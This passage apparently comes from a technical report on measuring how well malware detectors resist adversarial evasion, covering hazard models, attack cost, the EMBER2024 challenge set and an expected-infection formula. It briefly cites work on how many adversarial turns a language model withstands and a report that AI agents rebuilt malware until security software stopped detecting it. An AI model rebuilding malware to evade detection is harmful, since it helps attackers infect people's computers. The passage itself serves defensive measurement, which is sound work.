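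$$S(t)=\exp\left(-\int_0^t h(\tau)\,d\tau\right).$$

At a constant hazard of 2% per attempt, about 13.5% of programs are still detected after 100 attempts, close to the earlier calculation for independent variants. If only a tenth of the programs are vulnerable, a hazard that starts at 2% falls below 0.03% after 20 attempts, because nearly all the vulnerable programs have already evaded detection. Plotting the hazard can therefore show whether repeated attempts are likely to succeed.

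*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses similar survival models to study how many turns of an adversarial conversation a language model withstands. One kind of survival model estimates how much each factor multiplies the hazard, and another estimates how much each factor lengthens or shortens the time to failure. A malware tester could use either kind to estimate the effect of adversarial training after adjusting for malware family and file size.

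Timing attacks in seconds makes a slow detector look more robust than a fast one with the same weaknesses. Meyers and colleagues found that deeper networks took slightly longer to defeat, but mainly because they took longer to classify each image. Counting queries avoids this problem but leaves out the effort of developing the attack and checking that the altered malware still works.

Meyers and colleagues also compare costs, and call a model clearly broken if improving it costs the defender more than finding an input that fools it costs the attacker. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025) extends the comparison to the cost of hardware. The test is strict for malware detectors, since a vendor trains a detector once and can then protect millions of computers. A fairer comparison would set the vendor's cost against attackers' total spending, including what they spend on every new variant.

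### Malware that antivirus products missed

Laboratory attacks may differ from what criminals do, so testers also need malware that has evaded detection in practice. One source is the EMBER2024 challenge set, for which Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal initially missed. The researchers counted a file as malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it when it was scanned again at least 30 days later.

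*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* reports that its detector caught 94.48% of the malware in the ordinary test set at a false positive rate of 1%, but performed substantially worse on the challenge files. Joyce and colleagues measure the drop with the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a detector finds most of the malware with few false alarms and reaches 1 for a perfect detector.

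| Malicious files in the test | Number | Score | Score from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 0.997 | 0.50 |
| Families absent from training | 2,709 | 0.899 | 0.01 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 0.572 | 0.02 |

Part of the drop from the first row occurs because the measure falls when malicious files make up a smaller share of the test. But this can't explain why the challenge files score so much lower than the new families, which made up an even smaller share. The challenge files are harder to detect, and their being new is probably not the main reason.

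The set doesn't include the unaltered version of each file, so it can't be used to calculate an attack success rate. Nobody knows how many of the files' authors were trying to evade machine learning. The files evaded other products, and an attacker who targeted the detector under test might do much better. Malware that every product still missed at the second scan isn't in the set, and the labelling rule would count it as benign. Most of the files also date from the same months as the training data, so the set doesn't test detection of future malware.

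### From a success rate to expected infections

A defender deciding how much to spend needs to know how many infections to expect. Suppose $N$ malicious files reach the detector in a year, and it misses a share $m$ of them without any alteration. A share $a$ of the files come from attackers who adapt to the detector, and these attackers succeed with a share $e$ of the malware it would otherwise catch. If a share $q$ of missed files get past all other defences and infect a computer, the expected number of infections is

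$$Nq\,[\,m+a(1-m)e\,].$$

The table gives illustrative values for a large organisation.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $N$, malicious files per year | 100,000 | partly a guess, since logs omit malware that nobody noticed |
| $m$, missed without alteration | 5% | measured on recent malware |
| $e$, success of adaptive attackers | 39% to 58% | the two-sided bound after the new kind of change |
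| $a$, share from adaptive attackers | 5% | a guess |
| $q$, share of misses that cause an infection | 10% | a guess |

These values give between 685 and 776 infections a year, of which 500 come from unaltered malware. If 50% of attackers adapt instead of 5%, the total rises to between about 2,350 and 3,260. The guess about how many attackers adapt therefore affects this total far more than the remaining uncertainty about the detector does. The range for $e$ is pessimistic because it assumes that every adaptive attacker does at least as well as the tester.

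There is little evidence for choosing $a$. In a study described by NIST, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images, not optimised attacks. The 2% share can't be applied to malware, partly because the researchers looked only at uncertain cases. Anthropic reported that AI agents rebuilt malware until security software stopped detecting it. This shows that some malware authors adapt, but the report doesn't include a count.

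The share may also depend on the defence. NIST argues that testing is worthwhile despite the theoretical limits on robustness, because blocking many attacks can raise the effort required beyond what some attackers are willing or able to make. It advises organisations facing high stakes to consider measures beyond adversarial testing, but deliberately does not say how they should decide.

The formula also treats the other defences as equally good against altered and unaltered malware. If they rely on features similar to the detector's, a program altered to evade the detector may evade them too. If half the altered programs that evade the detector cause an infection, instead of a tenth, and 5% of files come from adaptive attackers, the expected total rises from 685–776 infections to about 1,430–1,880. A defender can replace much of this guess with a measurement by also running the altered programs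 from the attack tests through the other defences.
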